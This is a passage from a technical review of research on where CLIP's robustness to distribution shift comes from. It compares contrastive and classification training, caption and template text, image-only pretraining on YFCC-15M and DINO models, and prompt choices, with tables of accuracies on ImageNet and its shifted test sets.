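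The higher ImageNet accuracy does not carry over to the shifted sets. The template-trained model is 1.8 points better than the classifier on ImageNet but 0.6 worse on ImageNetV2, 4.1 worse on ImageNet-R, 3.3 worse on ImageNet-Sketch and 1.8 worse on ObjectNet. With stronger augmentation, its lead on ImageNet grows to 4.8 points, but it is still behind on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. If the contrastive loss were the source of CLIP's robustness, these models should have been more robust than the classifiers, but they are somewhat less robust.

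The template-trained model shares its loss, optimiser and type of text encoder with the caption-trained models, but it has none of their advantage on ObjectNet. The model trained on templates followed by captions scores 1.5 points more on ObjectNet than a classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy, so the captions seem to help on this test set. Perhaps words for the surroundings, such as "lake" and "water", help a model to tell an object from its background, which ObjectNet varies at random. None of these runs tests that explanation, and the template-trained model is also much more accurate on ImageNet than the caption-trained ones. A cleaner test would use template models trained on subsets small enough to lower their ImageNet accuracy to about 30%, but Fang and colleagues don't report such runs.

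### A text encoder trained on 400 million pairs

The text encoder in these experiments learns language from fewer than half a million captions. OpenAI's learned from 400 million, so the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP could come from a text encoder that represents language much better. To test this, Fang and colleagues started the text encoder from OpenAI's weights and the image encoder from random ones. They kept training the text encoder in one set of runs and froze it in another, so that only the image encoder changed.

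| Text encoder | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| OpenAI's weights, still learning | 35.6 | 28.0 | 13.3 | 4.0 | 10.9 |
| OpenAI's weights, frozen | 38.3 | 30.2 | 15.5 | 5.0 | 11.6 |

The pretrained encoder improved accuracy on every test set, and freezing it helped further. ImageNet accuracy followed the same pattern in all six versions of the captions that Fang and colleagues tried. The relative gain was largest for the version with the least text, the 197,000 titles that passed the English filter, where ImageNet accuracy rose from 15.7% to 19.9% with OpenAI's weights and to 23.4% with the encoder frozen. Wen and colleagues also got better results with the frozen encoder on a different set of images, from the web collection LAION-400M. When the encoder kept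 training, the results were close to those from a random start, which they attribute to overfitting.

But the improvement on the shifted sets is about what the higher ImageNet accuracy predicts. The same interpolation as before gives these differences from a classifier of equal ImageNet accuracy, in points:

| Text encoder | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
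| Random start | −1.3 | −1.0 | −1.4 | +2.2 |
| OpenAI's weights, still learning | −0.9 | −0.6 | −1.3 | +2.2 |
| OpenAI's weights, frozen | −0.7 | +0.3 | −1.2 | +1.7 |

The differences change by at most 1.3 points from the first row to the last, so the pretrained encoder hardly affects robustness. This is strong evidence against one version of the language hypothesis, in which what the text encoder has learned is enough to make an image encoder robust. OpenAI trained its text encoder together with a robust image encoder, so the text encoder's vectors may contain information about how things look in photographs and drawings. An image encoder trained to match those vectors on ImageNet pictures still didn't become robust.

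### Training on all of ImageNet

Fang and colleagues also trained CLIP-style models on the whole ImageNet training set, for 90 epochs instead of 32. They paired every image with a template containing its class name. Captions were available for only about 36% of the images, and they tried several ways of adding them.

| Text for each image | Text encoder | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Template | random start | 76.6 |
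| Template | OpenAI's weights at the start | 76.6 |
| Template joined to the caption | random start | 76.8 |
| Template joined to the caption | OpenAI's weights at the start | 76.9 |
| Template, with the caption as text augmentation | random start | 76.4 |
| Template and caption, each contrasted with the image | random start | 76.0 |

An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 77.15%, so contrastive training with templates is nearly as accurate as classification. Adding captions to the templates made little difference. On ImageNet-Captions alone, the same change had reduced accuracy from 50.5% to 34.7%. This drop probably disappeared here because almost two thirds of the images still had only a template, from which the model could learn the class names. Fang and colleagues describe these runs as non-exhaustive and leave open whether language can improve ImageNet accuracy.

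The first row matters most for robustness. The template-trained model in that row has almost the same ImageNet accuracy as OpenAI's CLIP, which scored 76.2% and beat a ResNet-101 by 35 to 51 points on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. Yet Fang and colleagues report that the template-trained model behaves like an equivalent classifier. The contrastive loss therefore does not provide this robustness, even at high accuracy, when the images come from ImageNet and the text contains only class names. They give no accuracies under distribution shift for the runs with captions, so this experiment does not show whether free text would help at the same ImageNet accuracy.

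### Differences in optimiser and training length

Apart from the loss and the text, the most worrying difference between the contrastive models and the classifiers is the optimiser. In *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) trained more than 20,000 models to compare how SGD and its variants, and adaptive optimisers such as Adam, from which AdamW derives, affect accuracy after a distribution shift. Among models with equally high accuracy on the original distribution, those trained using SGD with momentum were more accurate after the shift than those trained using Adam on 11 of 12 tasks.

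In one task close to the present case, they trained ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet and tested them on pictures whose backgrounds came from other images. The best model trained with momentum SGD scored 80.09% and the best trained with Adam 77.90%, although the two optimisers reached the same highest accuracy on the original pictures. If this carries over, AdamW may have lowered the contrastive models' scores by a point or two, about the size of their shortfall on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. It would not explain their advantage on ObjectNet, where a changed background is part of the shift and AdamW should have been a handicap.

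Other evidence suggests that the optimiser has a smaller effect. Miller and colleagues varied the optimiser settings, regularisation and training length of models trained on CIFAR-10. All of these changes moved the models along the existing line ($R^2 = 0.99$), and the pattern held on several other datasets. Naganuma and colleagues tested AdamW only on product reviews, where its average accuracy after the shift was the same as that of momentum SGD (53.33%) and slightly above Adam's (52.67%). The optimiser could therefore hide a small benefit of the contrastive loss or of language, but it is very unlikely to hide one of 35 points or more.

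The difference in training length seems less important. Wen and colleagues trained contrastive models on ImageNet-Captions for both 32 and 90 epochs and saw no notable benefit from the longer training. In their comparison of contrastive and classification training, they also made the classifier more like CLIP by scaling its image and class vectors to length one and adding a learnable temperature. But they still trained the classifier with SGD and the contrastive model with AdamW, and they measured robustness to unequal class sizes, so their experiments do not show whether the choice of optimiser affects robustness to distribution shift.

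Chance differences between runs are harder to judge, because Fang and colleagues give a single score for each setting and no measure of spread. Scores can vary considerably between runs. Naganuma and colleagues trained a model with Adam on a set of photographs and artworks from three random starting points, and got accuracies under distribution shift of 81.2%, 85.7% and 87.1%. With momentum SGD, the three results were within 1.3 points of each other. A difference of one or two points in any single row of Fang and colleagues' tables therefore means little, and only patterns that recur across rows deserve much weight.

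### Low accuracy and uniform pictures

The best caption-trained models score between 31% and 38% on ImageNet, about half the accuracy of the OpenAI model in the original comparison. On ImageNet-Sketch, the models trained on captions alone from a random start get at most 3.0% right. That is well above the chance rate of 0.1%, but such low scores make it hard to tell a robust model from a fragile one. In the matched comparison, a classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy as the caption-trained model recognises about one and a half times as many sketches, although the gap is only 1.4 points.

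Even so, an advantage as large as that of OpenAI's CLIP would have been visible. If CLIP's lead over the ResNet-101 were the same on the logit scale at every level of accuracy, a contrastive model with 31.5% on ImageNet should score about 31% on ImageNetV2, 64% on ImageNet-R, 16% on ImageNet-Sketch and 29% on ObjectNet. The assumption is crude, and the figure for ImageNet-R is implausibly high. But even a quarter of the lead would put the model at about 20% on ImageNet-R and 6% on ImageNet-Sketch, whereas Fang and colleagues measured 10.9% and 2.7%. The model shows part of CLIP's lead only on ObjectNet, where it has just under a fifth of it.

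That calculation assumes that trends at low accuracy continue at high accuracy. *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) objects that these trends may not continue when the loss changes, even if the training data stay the same. The template-trained model partly answers this objection because it uses the contrastive loss and reaches a high accuracy, 76.6% on ImageNet. It does not show whether free text becomes more useful as models improve.

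The choice of images limits the conclusion more than any of these technical differences do. All the models in this comparison were trained on ImageNet images, so they could learn little about other styles from free text. Language might still help on a more varied collection.

The experiments show that the contrastive loss and free text are not enough to produce CLIP's robustness, because models trained with both on ImageNet pictures lack it. Whether robustness is possible without them cannot be settled by these experiments, since that would require a robust model trained on other pictures with neither the contrastive loss nor free text.

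## Changing the images and removing the text encoder

The experiments on ImageNet pictures do not show where CLIP's robustness comes from. If it comes from the training images, a model trained on suitable images should be robust even without a text encoder.

Fang and colleagues tested this prediction on YFCC-15M, because CLIP-style models trained on it are already more robust than ImageNet classifiers. YFCC-15M consists of the 14,829,396 images in the Yahoo Flickr Creative Commons dataset that have an English title or description. Both YFCC-15M and ImageNet-Captions come from Flickr, but nobody collected the YFCC images by searching for a fixed list of classes or checked what they show.

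The procedure first trains an image encoder on the pictures alone. It then turns the encoder into a classifier, using labels found by a simple word search of the captions.

### Learning from pictures alone

The first stage uses SimCLR, a training method that needs neither labels nor text. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. SimCLR makes two random variants, or views, of every picture in a batch by cropping it, distorting its colours and blurring it. The encoder turns each view into a vector, and a small additional network (the projection head) turns that vector into a second one, $z$, which enters the loss. A batch of $N$ pictures yields $2N$ views. If view $j$ comes from the same picture as view $i$, the loss for $i$ is

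$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{z_i\cdot z_k/\tau}}$$

with all vectors scaled to length one. The sum runs over the other $2N-1$ views, so the model has to pick out the one matching view among $2N-2$ views of other pictures. This is essentially CLIP's contrastive loss with a second view of the picture in place of the text. After training, the projection head is no longer needed and only the encoder remains.

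The colour distortion matters because two crops of a photograph usually have similar colours, so a model could match them without learning anything about their content. In tests with a ResNet-50, stronger colour distortion raised the ImageNet accuracy of a linear probe from 59.6% to 63.2%, but lowered that of an ordinary classifier from 77.0% to 75.7%.

Fang and colleagues took their SimCLR model from *SLIP* (Mu, Kirillov and colleagues, 2021), which trained both SimCLR and CLIP-style models on YFCC-15M for 25 epochs. Both used the same image encoder, ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that cuts a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and processes them as a sequence. Neither trained encoder is clearly better. With the encoders frozen, linear probes trained on ImageNet reached 64.0% accuracy for SimCLR and 66.5% for CLIP-style training. When Mu and colleagues trained the whole network further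 on ImageNet, SimCLR reached 82.5% and the CLIP-style model 80.5%.

### Labels from captions

A SimCLR encoder cannot classify images by itself because nothing connects its vectors to class names. A linear probe trained on ImageNet would connect them, but it would also bring ImageNet pictures back into the training, and such a probe removed most of the effective robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Fang and colleagues therefore needed labelled pictures from YFCC itself.

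They searched each picture's title and description for the names of the ImageNet classes and their synonyms. If the text matched exactly one class, they used that class as the picture's caption-matched label, and they discarded the rest of the pictures. For example, they labeled a picture "church" because its caption described a church seen across the ruins of an abbey. This left 1,694,125 pictures, or 11.4% of the collection, in 953 of the 1,000 classes.

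Class sizes range from a single picture to 280,351, about one in six of all the pictures. The matching rule probably accounts for many of the 47 missing classes, although Fang and colleagues describe them as absent from the captions. The missing classes include "tiger shark", "sea lion" and "acorn squash". Since "tiger", "lion" and "acorn" are also ImageNet classes, a caption containing "tiger shark" matches two classes, so the rule discards the picture.

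In the second stage, Fang and colleagues fine-tuned the SimCLR model on these labels with the ordinary softmax cross-entropy loss. They trained for one epoch in batches of 64, or about 26,500 weight updates, using a class-balanced sampler that draws every class equally often. If an epoch has as many draws as there are pictures, each class is drawn about 1,800 times. The smallest class has only one picture, so the model would train on that picture about 1,800 times, with different random alterations. It would never train on most pictures of the largest class.

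### Nearly the same robustness as CLIP-style training

The resulting classifier reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% across the distribution shifts, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of the CLIP-style model trained on all the pictures and captions of YFCC-15M. Fang and colleagues credit the CLIP-style result to Mu and colleagues, whose own table gives 37.6% for ImageNet. In the plots, both models lie above the trend for ImageNet classifiers, with similar effective robustness.

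The calculation below roughly estimates the size of this gain by interpolating, as before, between the classifiers trained on ImageNet-Captions in the previous experiments. It assumes that the average covers ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, the four test sets in Fang and colleagues' main plot.

| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet (%) | Average shift accuracy (%) | ImageNet-Captions classifier at the same ImageNet accuracy, estimated (%) | Difference (points) |
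|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-style, all captions | 37.9 | 19.9 | 15.4 | +4.5 |
| SimCLR, then caption-matched labels | 35.7 | 18.8 | 14.3 | +4.5 |

The two models have the same advantage to within a tenth of a point. If the average includes ImageNet-A, the advantages become 7.0 and 6.8 points. Some of the advantage may come from the network architecture, because the ImageNet-Captions classifiers are ResNets and changing the network alone can account for a point or two. But the YFCC models share one architecture, so the architecture cannot explain why they are equally robust.

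The YFCC models' gain is much smaller than that of OpenAI's CLIP, which beat a ResNet-101 by an average of 33 points on these four sets. Comparing raw points is misleading because the OpenAI model is twice as accurate on ImageNet, but even on the logit scale, the YFCC models' advantage is only between a fifth and a quarter of OpenAI's. The experiment shows that training without a text encoder can match CLIP-style training on YFCC-15M, but applying this conclusion to OpenAI's much more robust CLIP is an extrapolation.

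### What the classifier depends on

Fang and colleagues varied the second stage and measured the ImageNet accuracy of each version. "Basic" augmentation means random crops, mirror images and colour changes. The last row uses RandAugment, which applies several randomly chosen alterations to each image.

| Starting weights | Words matched | Sampling | Augmentation | Epochs | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
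|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | class names | balanced | basic | 1 | 3.6 |
| Random | class names | balanced | basic | 20 | 5.7 |
| SimCLR | class names | unbalanced | basic | 1 | 15.0 |
| SimCLR | class names | balanced | basic | 1 | 32.1 |
| SimCLR | class names | balanced | basic | 2 | 30.4 |
| SimCLR | class names | balanced | basic | 5 | 27.1 |
| SimCLR | class names and synonyms | balanced | basic | 1 | 34.5 |
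| SimCLR | class names and synonyms | balanced | RandAugment | 1 | 35.7 |

SimCLR pretraining has by far the largest effect. With the same labels and settings, it raises accuracy from 3.6% to 32.1%, while training for 20 epochs without it reaches only 5.7%. A vision transformer learns little from 1.7 million noisy, very unevenly distributed labels alone, so the final model must have learned most of its image features during pretraining.

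Class balancing is the next most important choice, raising accuracy from 15.0% to 32.1%. Without it, the model learns to favour the classes that Flickr users mention most, whereas every class is equally common in the ImageNet test set. CLIP-style training needs no such correction, which fits Wen and colleagues' finding that it is less sensitive to unequal class sizes. The classifier has no text encoder but, unlike the CLIP-style model, it uses a list of the test classes during training.

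Longer fine-tuning makes the model worse. Fang and colleagues attribute this to wrong labels and cite work showing that stopping early can help when labels are noisy. A caption may mention a church that isn't in the picture, and a model that trains for long enough can memorise such errors. Repeatedly seeing the few pictures in the smallest classes might have a similar effect.

The labels also seem to limit accuracy more than the encoder does. The SimCLR encoder reached 64.0% with a linear probe trained on ImageNet labels, 28 points more than with caption-matched labels. Similarly, the CLIP-style model scored 29 points higher with a linear probe than it did zero-shot. The missing classes also lower accuracy slightly. If the test covered all 1,000 classes, a score of 35.7% means the classifier recognised 37.5% of the pictures from the 953 classes it could learn.

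Because the ablations give only ImageNet accuracy, they don't show whether balancing, synonyms or augmentation changes robustness.

### How much language remains

Fang and colleagues conclude that language pretraining is "not necessary for effective robustness". The experiment supports this if "language" means a text encoder that learns from whole captions. The first stage uses no text, and the second reduces each caption to one of 953 labels. For example, a title describing a watercolour of a church and one describing a photograph of a church both become "church", so the classifier never learns from the words for style or surroundings.

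Language still determines which images the model trains on and which labels they get. YFCC-15M contains only images with English text, and the labels come from class names that Flickr users wrote in their captions. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this indirect role. They argue that text makes it easy to assemble a varied training set, since nobody has to label the images consistently, and that this variety produces the robustness. If so, the same images with labels from human annotators should work at least as well. They did not test this, and labeling 15 million images by hand would be expensive.

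The SimCLR stage also uses a contrastive loss, so the experiment does not show that a model can be robust without one. SimCLR itself is unlikely to be the cause of the robustness, because Fang and colleagues found little or no effective robustness in models pretrained with similar methods on ImageNet images.

It is harder to tell which of the YFCC pictures matter. The encoder learned from all 14.8 million in the first stage and from the 1.7 million labelled ones in the second. Fang and colleagues note that a classifier trained from random weights on the labelled pictures alone is too weak to compare with CLIP, at about 5% accuracy, so it can't show whether those pictures are enough. Later experiments produced usable classifiers from caption-matched YFCC labels, but these were less robust than CLIP-style models, so the image-only pretraining looks essential to matching CLIP's robustness. A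 model pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the YFCC labels would help separate the effects of the two stages, but Fang and colleagues don't include one.

Finally, the argument compares only two image distributions. YFCC-15M differs from ImageNet in its subject matter, lack of human checking, class balance and size. Replacing one dataset with the other changes robustness, but we cannot tell from this comparison which difference is responsible. Fang and colleagues had already ruled out size, though only with subsets of ImageNet and similar datasets.

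### CLIP and DINO on the same ten million images

In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared CLIP with DINO, an image-only method. They used a new source of pictures, training both models on the same 10 million images from DataComp, a collection of image–text pairs from the web. DINO trains one network to reproduce the output of another, its "teacher", for a different view of the same picture. The teacher's weights are a slowly changing average of the first network's weights. The loss is not contrastive, because it doesn't compare the picture with other pictures.

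The two models share their architecture (ViT-B/16), optimiser (AdamW), learning rate and number of epochs (20), so this comparison avoids the differences in optimiser and training length that complicate the ImageNet-Captions results. Liu and colleagues then trained linear probes on the frozen encoders, with these results:

| Test set | CLIP (%) | DINO (%) | CLIP minus DINO (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
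| ImageNet | 65.8 | 66.4 | −0.6 |
| ImageNetV2 | 53.0 | 53.5 | −0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7 | 92.1 | −1.4 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 82.8 | 86.0 | −3.2 |
| Stanford Cars | 74.7 | 54.1 | +20.6 |
| CUB (bird species) | 52.3 | 43.0 | +9.3 |
| Flowers | 78.7 | 80.7 | −2.0 |

CIFAR-10.1 is a reproduction of the CIFAR-10 test set, just as ImageNetV2 is a reproduction of the ImageNet test set. CLIP, which is trained with text, has no advantage over DINO on either shift. From ImageNet to ImageNetV2, CLIP loses 12.8 points and DINO loses 12.9. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, CLIP loses 7.9 points and DINO loses 6.1.

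Language makes a large difference in telling apart car models, the task in Stanford Cars, and bird species. Captions often contain these names, while training DINO to match two views of one picture does little to help it distinguish car models. But DINO is slightly better on flowers, so language does not help on every task with closely related classes.

Liu and colleagues interpret their results as agreeing with those of Fang and colleagues, and the results do agree on the two shifts Liu and colleagues tested. They also write that the scale of the training data governs robustness, but the matched comparison cannot show this because both models trained on the same 10 million images.

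Their evidence on robustness is also narrower than the matched design suggests. Both classifiers are linear probes trained on ImageNet, and both lose nearly 13 points on ImageNetV2, which is close to the usual drop for ImageNet classifiers. The experiment may therefore have compared two classifiers that both have little effective robustness.

Both shifts are also mild, because the new test sets were made by repeating the original data collection. OpenAI's CLIP had its largest advantages on renditions, sketches and unusual viewpoints, none of which Liu and colleagues tested. They found that, in pairs of images on which the models disagreed strongly, CLIP tended to group pictures by object type or visible text, while DINO responded more to colour and style. A model that groups pictures by style might well do worse on sketches, even if it matches CLIP on new photographs.

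### Image-only training at larger scale

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, made a matched comparison with 200 times as many images. They trained CLIP and a version of DINO called Web-DINO on 2 billion images from MetaCLIP, a dataset built to resemble OpenAI's CLIP data. The image encoders had between 1 and 7 billion parameters. They mainly tested how well a language model could answer questions about pictures using each encoder. CLIP had the higher average over 16 benchmarks with 1 billion parameters (52.3% against 49.0%), but Web-DINO was slightly ahead with 7 billion (53.9% against 53.0%).

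The kind of training images mattered here too. Web-DINO models trained on ImageNet averaged only about 46% and did not improve with size. When Fan and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model only on the 1.3% of the web pictures that showed charts, tables or documents, its average on tasks that require reading text and charts rose from 26.8% to 40.4%. CLIP scored 36.1% after training on the full set with captions. Choosing suitable images thus more than made up for the lack of language on a skill that seems to depend on it. But Fan and colleagues did not test the models on the shifted versions of ImageNet.

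*DINOv3* (2025) fills part of this gap. It introduces a newer image-only model and compares linear probes trained on ImageNet for a range of frozen encoders, including the largest Web-DINO. SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder are recent models trained with text, like CLIP.

| Encoder | Text in training | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ObjectNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
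|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-DINO | no | 85.9 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 64.0 | 69.7 | 71.6 |
| DINOv2 | no | 87.3 | 79.5 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 66.4 | 81.7 |
| DINOv3 | no | 88.4 | 81.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 79.0 | 86.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | yes | 89.1 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 78.6 | 84.6 |
| Perception Encoder | yes | 89.3 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 80.2 | 89.0 |

DINOv3 comes within about one point of both text-trained models on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and it beats SigLIP 2 on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. An encoder trained without text can therefore support a classifier that does well on drawings and unusual viewpoints. This is stronger evidence than Liu and colleagues' results on two mild shifts, but the training images differ between models, so the table does not show how much text would add if the training images were the same.

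Web-DINO gives a closer comparison, because its training images resemble those used for OpenAI's CLIP. OpenAI's researchers trained a linear probe on CLIP that reached 85.4% accuracy on ImageNet, close to Web-DINO's 85.9%. Judging by the changes they reported from CLIP's zero-shot scores, the probe reached about 84% on ImageNet-R, 57% on ImageNet-Sketch and 69% on ObjectNet. Web-DINO is about 9 points worse on ImageNet-R, 7 points better on ImageNet-Sketch and 1 point better on ObjectNet. The comparison is rough, since Web-DINO is a far larger network and the test procedures differ, but it shows no general disadvantage from training without text. The CLIP models that Fan and colleagues trained on the same 2 billion images as Web-DINO would be a proper control, but *DINOv3* does not include them.

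## Prompts at test time and contrastive learning without text

Fang and colleagues also tested language at test time and the contrastive loss separately, as two of the five candidate causes. They tested language at test time by varying the prompts of a trained CLIP model. They had compared the contrastive loss with cross-entropy only in models that also have a text encoder, so they then examined models trained on images alone.

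### What a prompt can change

A zero-shot classifier is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. Suppose there are $K$ templates, and write $t_{c,k}$ for the vector of class $c$ in template $k$. OpenAI's method averages these vectors,

$$w_c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} t_{c,k}$$

and assigns each picture to the class whose average is closest. A new prompt moves the class vectors, but the image encoder and the vectors of the pictures stay the same.

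Radford and colleagues used templates because a bare class name can be ambiguous (ImageNet contains both construction cranes and cranes that are birds) and because the texts in CLIP's training set are rarely single words. "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over the bare names, and averaging 80 templates added another 3.5 points. Some of the 80 describe unusual pictures, and *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) quotes one for tattoos and one for objects in a video game. Such templates might help on the renditions in ImageNet-R.

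### Over a hundred prompts for one model

Fang and colleagues kept one trained CLIP model fixed and varied four features of the prompts:

| Feature | Options |
|---|---|
| Template | OpenAI's templates, no template, or random words |
| Source of class names | OpenAI's list, WordNet, or both |
| Number of templates | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 80 |
| Maximum number of synonyms per class | 1, 2 or 4 |

ImageNet took its classes from WordNet, a lexical database that lists synonyms such as "microwave" and "microwave oven". A random template is one to ten random words with the class name somewhere among them.

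In more than a hundred experiments, the choice of prompt often changed accuracy substantially. Some prompts increased effective robustness but made the model much less accurate. Fang and colleagues attribute the whole increase in effective robustness to the loss of accuracy, because mixing the model's answers with random guesses produced the same increase.

### The random-guess control

Suppose a model scores $a$ on ImageNet and $s$ on a shifted set. Keep a random fraction $\alpha$ of its answers and replace the rest with guesses. With 1,000 classes, guesses are almost never right, so the two accuracies fall to about $\alpha a$ and $\alpha s$. The effective robustness of the mixture is then

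$$\rho(\alpha) \approx \alpha s - \beta(\alpha a)$$

Suppose the baseline is $\beta(x) = 1.1x - 20$ and a model scores 60% on ImageNet and 50% on the shifted set. The baseline predicts $1.1 \times 60 - 20 = 46$, so the model's effective robustness is 4 points. Replacing half of its answers with random guesses lowers its accuracies to about 30% and 25%. The baseline now predicts $1.1 \times 30 - 20 = 13$, so effective robustness rises to 12 points although the model has learned nothing. Its relative robustness, the other measure that Taori and colleagues recommend, is −25 points, because its accuracy on the shifted set fell from 50% to 25%.

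The increase occurs because guessing reduces both accuracies by the same factor, whereas ordinary models that are weaker on ImageNet lose a larger share of their accuracy under the shift. In the example, the baseline predicts that a model with 60% accuracy on ImageNet keeps 77% of that accuracy, but a model with 30% keeps only 43%. The invented line exaggerates the effect, since it predicts negative accuracies under the shift for models below about 18% on ImageNet. A baseline fitted on the logit scale avoids negative predictions, but guessing still produces an increase.

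The same control can be applied to the models trained on YFCC-15M, whose ImageNet accuracy is only 36% to 38%. The following table uses accuracies given earlier and ignores the few correct guesses. The average covers ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

| Model | ImageNet (%) | Average shift accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet | 76.2 | 40.0 |
| The same, half of its answers replaced by guesses | 38.1 | 20.0 |
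| CLIP-style training on YFCC-15M | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 76.2 | 72.9 |
| The same, half of its answers replaced by guesses | 38.1 | 36.4 |

The CLIP-style YFCC model does no better on this average than an ordinary ImageNet classifier that guesses half the time. The model trained with SimCLR and caption-matched labels scored 18.8%, about the same as the 18.7% expected from an ImageNet classifier that guesses often enough to match its ImageNet accuracy. If the average that Fang and colleagues report also includes ImageNet-A, both YFCC models still score almost 4 points higher than these guessing classifiers.

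Part of the YFCC models' low accuracy could have an effect similar to guessing, although the models don't literally guess. With linear probes, their encoders scored nearly 30 points higher on ImageNet, so the models get many answers wrong because they connect pictures poorly to class names. When a model can't name a class, it loses accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted sets. However, the caption-trained models on ImageNet-Captions also learned class names from noisy text, and they showed no comparable advantage. The finding that the two YFCC models are equally robust still holds, but it is less certain that their advantage over ImageNet classifiers comes from the pictures, and more accurate models are needed to confirm it. Guessing cannot explain the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP, which is as accurate on ImageNet as the ResNet-101 in the table.

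### Later work on prompts

Roth and colleagues reached a similar result with prompts that improve accuracy. They used an OpenAI CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 image encoder and extended the standard template in two ways. One version added class descriptions written by the language model GPT-3, such as "a round shape" for a waffle. The other added random words and character strings, and averaged over 30 variants per class.

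| Text for each class | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard template | 62.0 | 54.7 | 66.0 | 40.7 | 29.6 |
| With GPT-3 descriptions | 63.1 | 55.8 | 65.1 | 41.1 | 29.2 |
| With random words and characters | 63.3 | 55.9 | 67.3 | 42.0 | 31.5 |

Random text raised accuracy by 1.3 points on ImageNet and by 1.2 to 1.9 points on the shifted sets, so the gap between them hardly changed. The GPT-3 descriptions did worse than random text on all five sets, even though they contain relevant information. Roth and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from averaging over many variants. Misleading text also had about the same effect on both kinds of test. When they gave each class the descriptions of another, accuracy was 3.5 points lower on ImageNet and 3.3 points lower on ImageNetV2 than with the correct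 descriptions.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) also concludes that the pretrained image representation is the main factor in robustness, and that learning prompts from data mainly makes training more efficient. *CARPRT* (2026) weights each prompt template separately for every class. Its gains are smaller on ImageNet and the shifted variants than on datasets of closely related classes.

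A prompt can also describe the shift. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) uses unlabelled pictures to find attributes that become more common under a shift, and turns them into templates, such as "A cartoon photo of a {class}" for ImageNet-R. Fang and colleagues did not single out this kind of prompt. Such prompts may well help, but finding them requires pictures from the new distribution, so the method adapts a model to a known shift rather than making it robust to an unexpected one.

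The same work includes a test on fruit in unusual colours, where a model may mistake a yellow aubergine for a lemon. A CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder scored 81.0% on ordinary pictures and 51.3% on the colour variants. Prompts that mention visual attributes raised these scores to 85.6% and 55.1%, but the drop between them grew slightly, from 29.8 to 30.5 points.

### Classifiers made from text and classifiers made from pictures

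All the prompt variants Fang and colleagues tried, including bare class names, build the classifier from text. The experiment therefore rules out the wording of the prompts as the source of CLIP's robustness, but it cannot show whether a classifier built from text is more robust than one trained on labelled images.

Radford and colleagues did find such a difference with linear probes, since zero-shot CLIP was more robust than a probe with the same ImageNet accuracy. But the probes don't use text, and they also learn from ImageNet pictures, so either could explain the gap. Radford and colleagues suspected that the cause was training on a particular distribution. A classifier trained on labelled pictures from another source would separate the two explanations.

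Models trained on ImageNet-Captions classify with prompts, just as OpenAI's CLIP does, but *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) confirms that they are not robust to the ImageNet shifts. A text-derived classifier is therefore not enough for robustness. The paper also finds that zero-shot models trained on larger web collections are robust, and that they keep a significant part of their robustness after fine-tuning on ImageNet, when labelled pictures have shaped the classifier.

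*DEFTS* (2026) compares the accuracy of two classifiers using bare class names, one fixed template and a set of hand-written templates. The first is the usual zero-shot classifier. The second projects picture vectors onto the subspace spanned by the text vectors, averages the projected vectors of each class's labelled pictures, and assigns a test picture to the class with the nearest average. Better templates steadily raised zero-shot accuracy but had much less effect on the second classifier. Wording seems to matter mainly for where the class vectors point, and less for how well the subspace separates the classes. The comparison did not measure robustness.

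Class names may matter more than templates when a test set's categories differ from ImageNet's. One of the video sets, for example, has a class "person", which an ImageNet classifier can predict only by combining its classes for baseball players, bridegrooms and scuba divers. Radford and colleagues gained 5 points by using each set's own class names, largely on sets like this. Using ObjectNet's own names raised accuracy there by 2.3 points, even though its classes overlap closely with ImageNet's. ImageNet accuracy stayed the same, so guessing does not explain the gain. Fang and colleagues took all their class names from lists for ImageNet, so their experiment does not cover this use of language. The gain on ObjectNet is still small compared with CLIP's 40-point lead over a ResNet-101 on that set.

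### Contrastive training on ImageNet pictures

To test the contrastive loss without text, Fang and colleagues evaluated several image-only models pretrained on ImageNet. All of them learn by comparing altered views of pictures, but in different ways:

- SimCLRv2 is a larger successor of SimCLR.
- MoCo also has to match two views of a picture, but takes the views of other pictures from a stored queue of earlier batches.
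- SwAV groups the views into clusters and predicts the cluster of one view from another view of the same picture.
- SimSiam predicts the vector of one view from that of another, without pushing different pictures apart. It is contrastive only in a loose sense.

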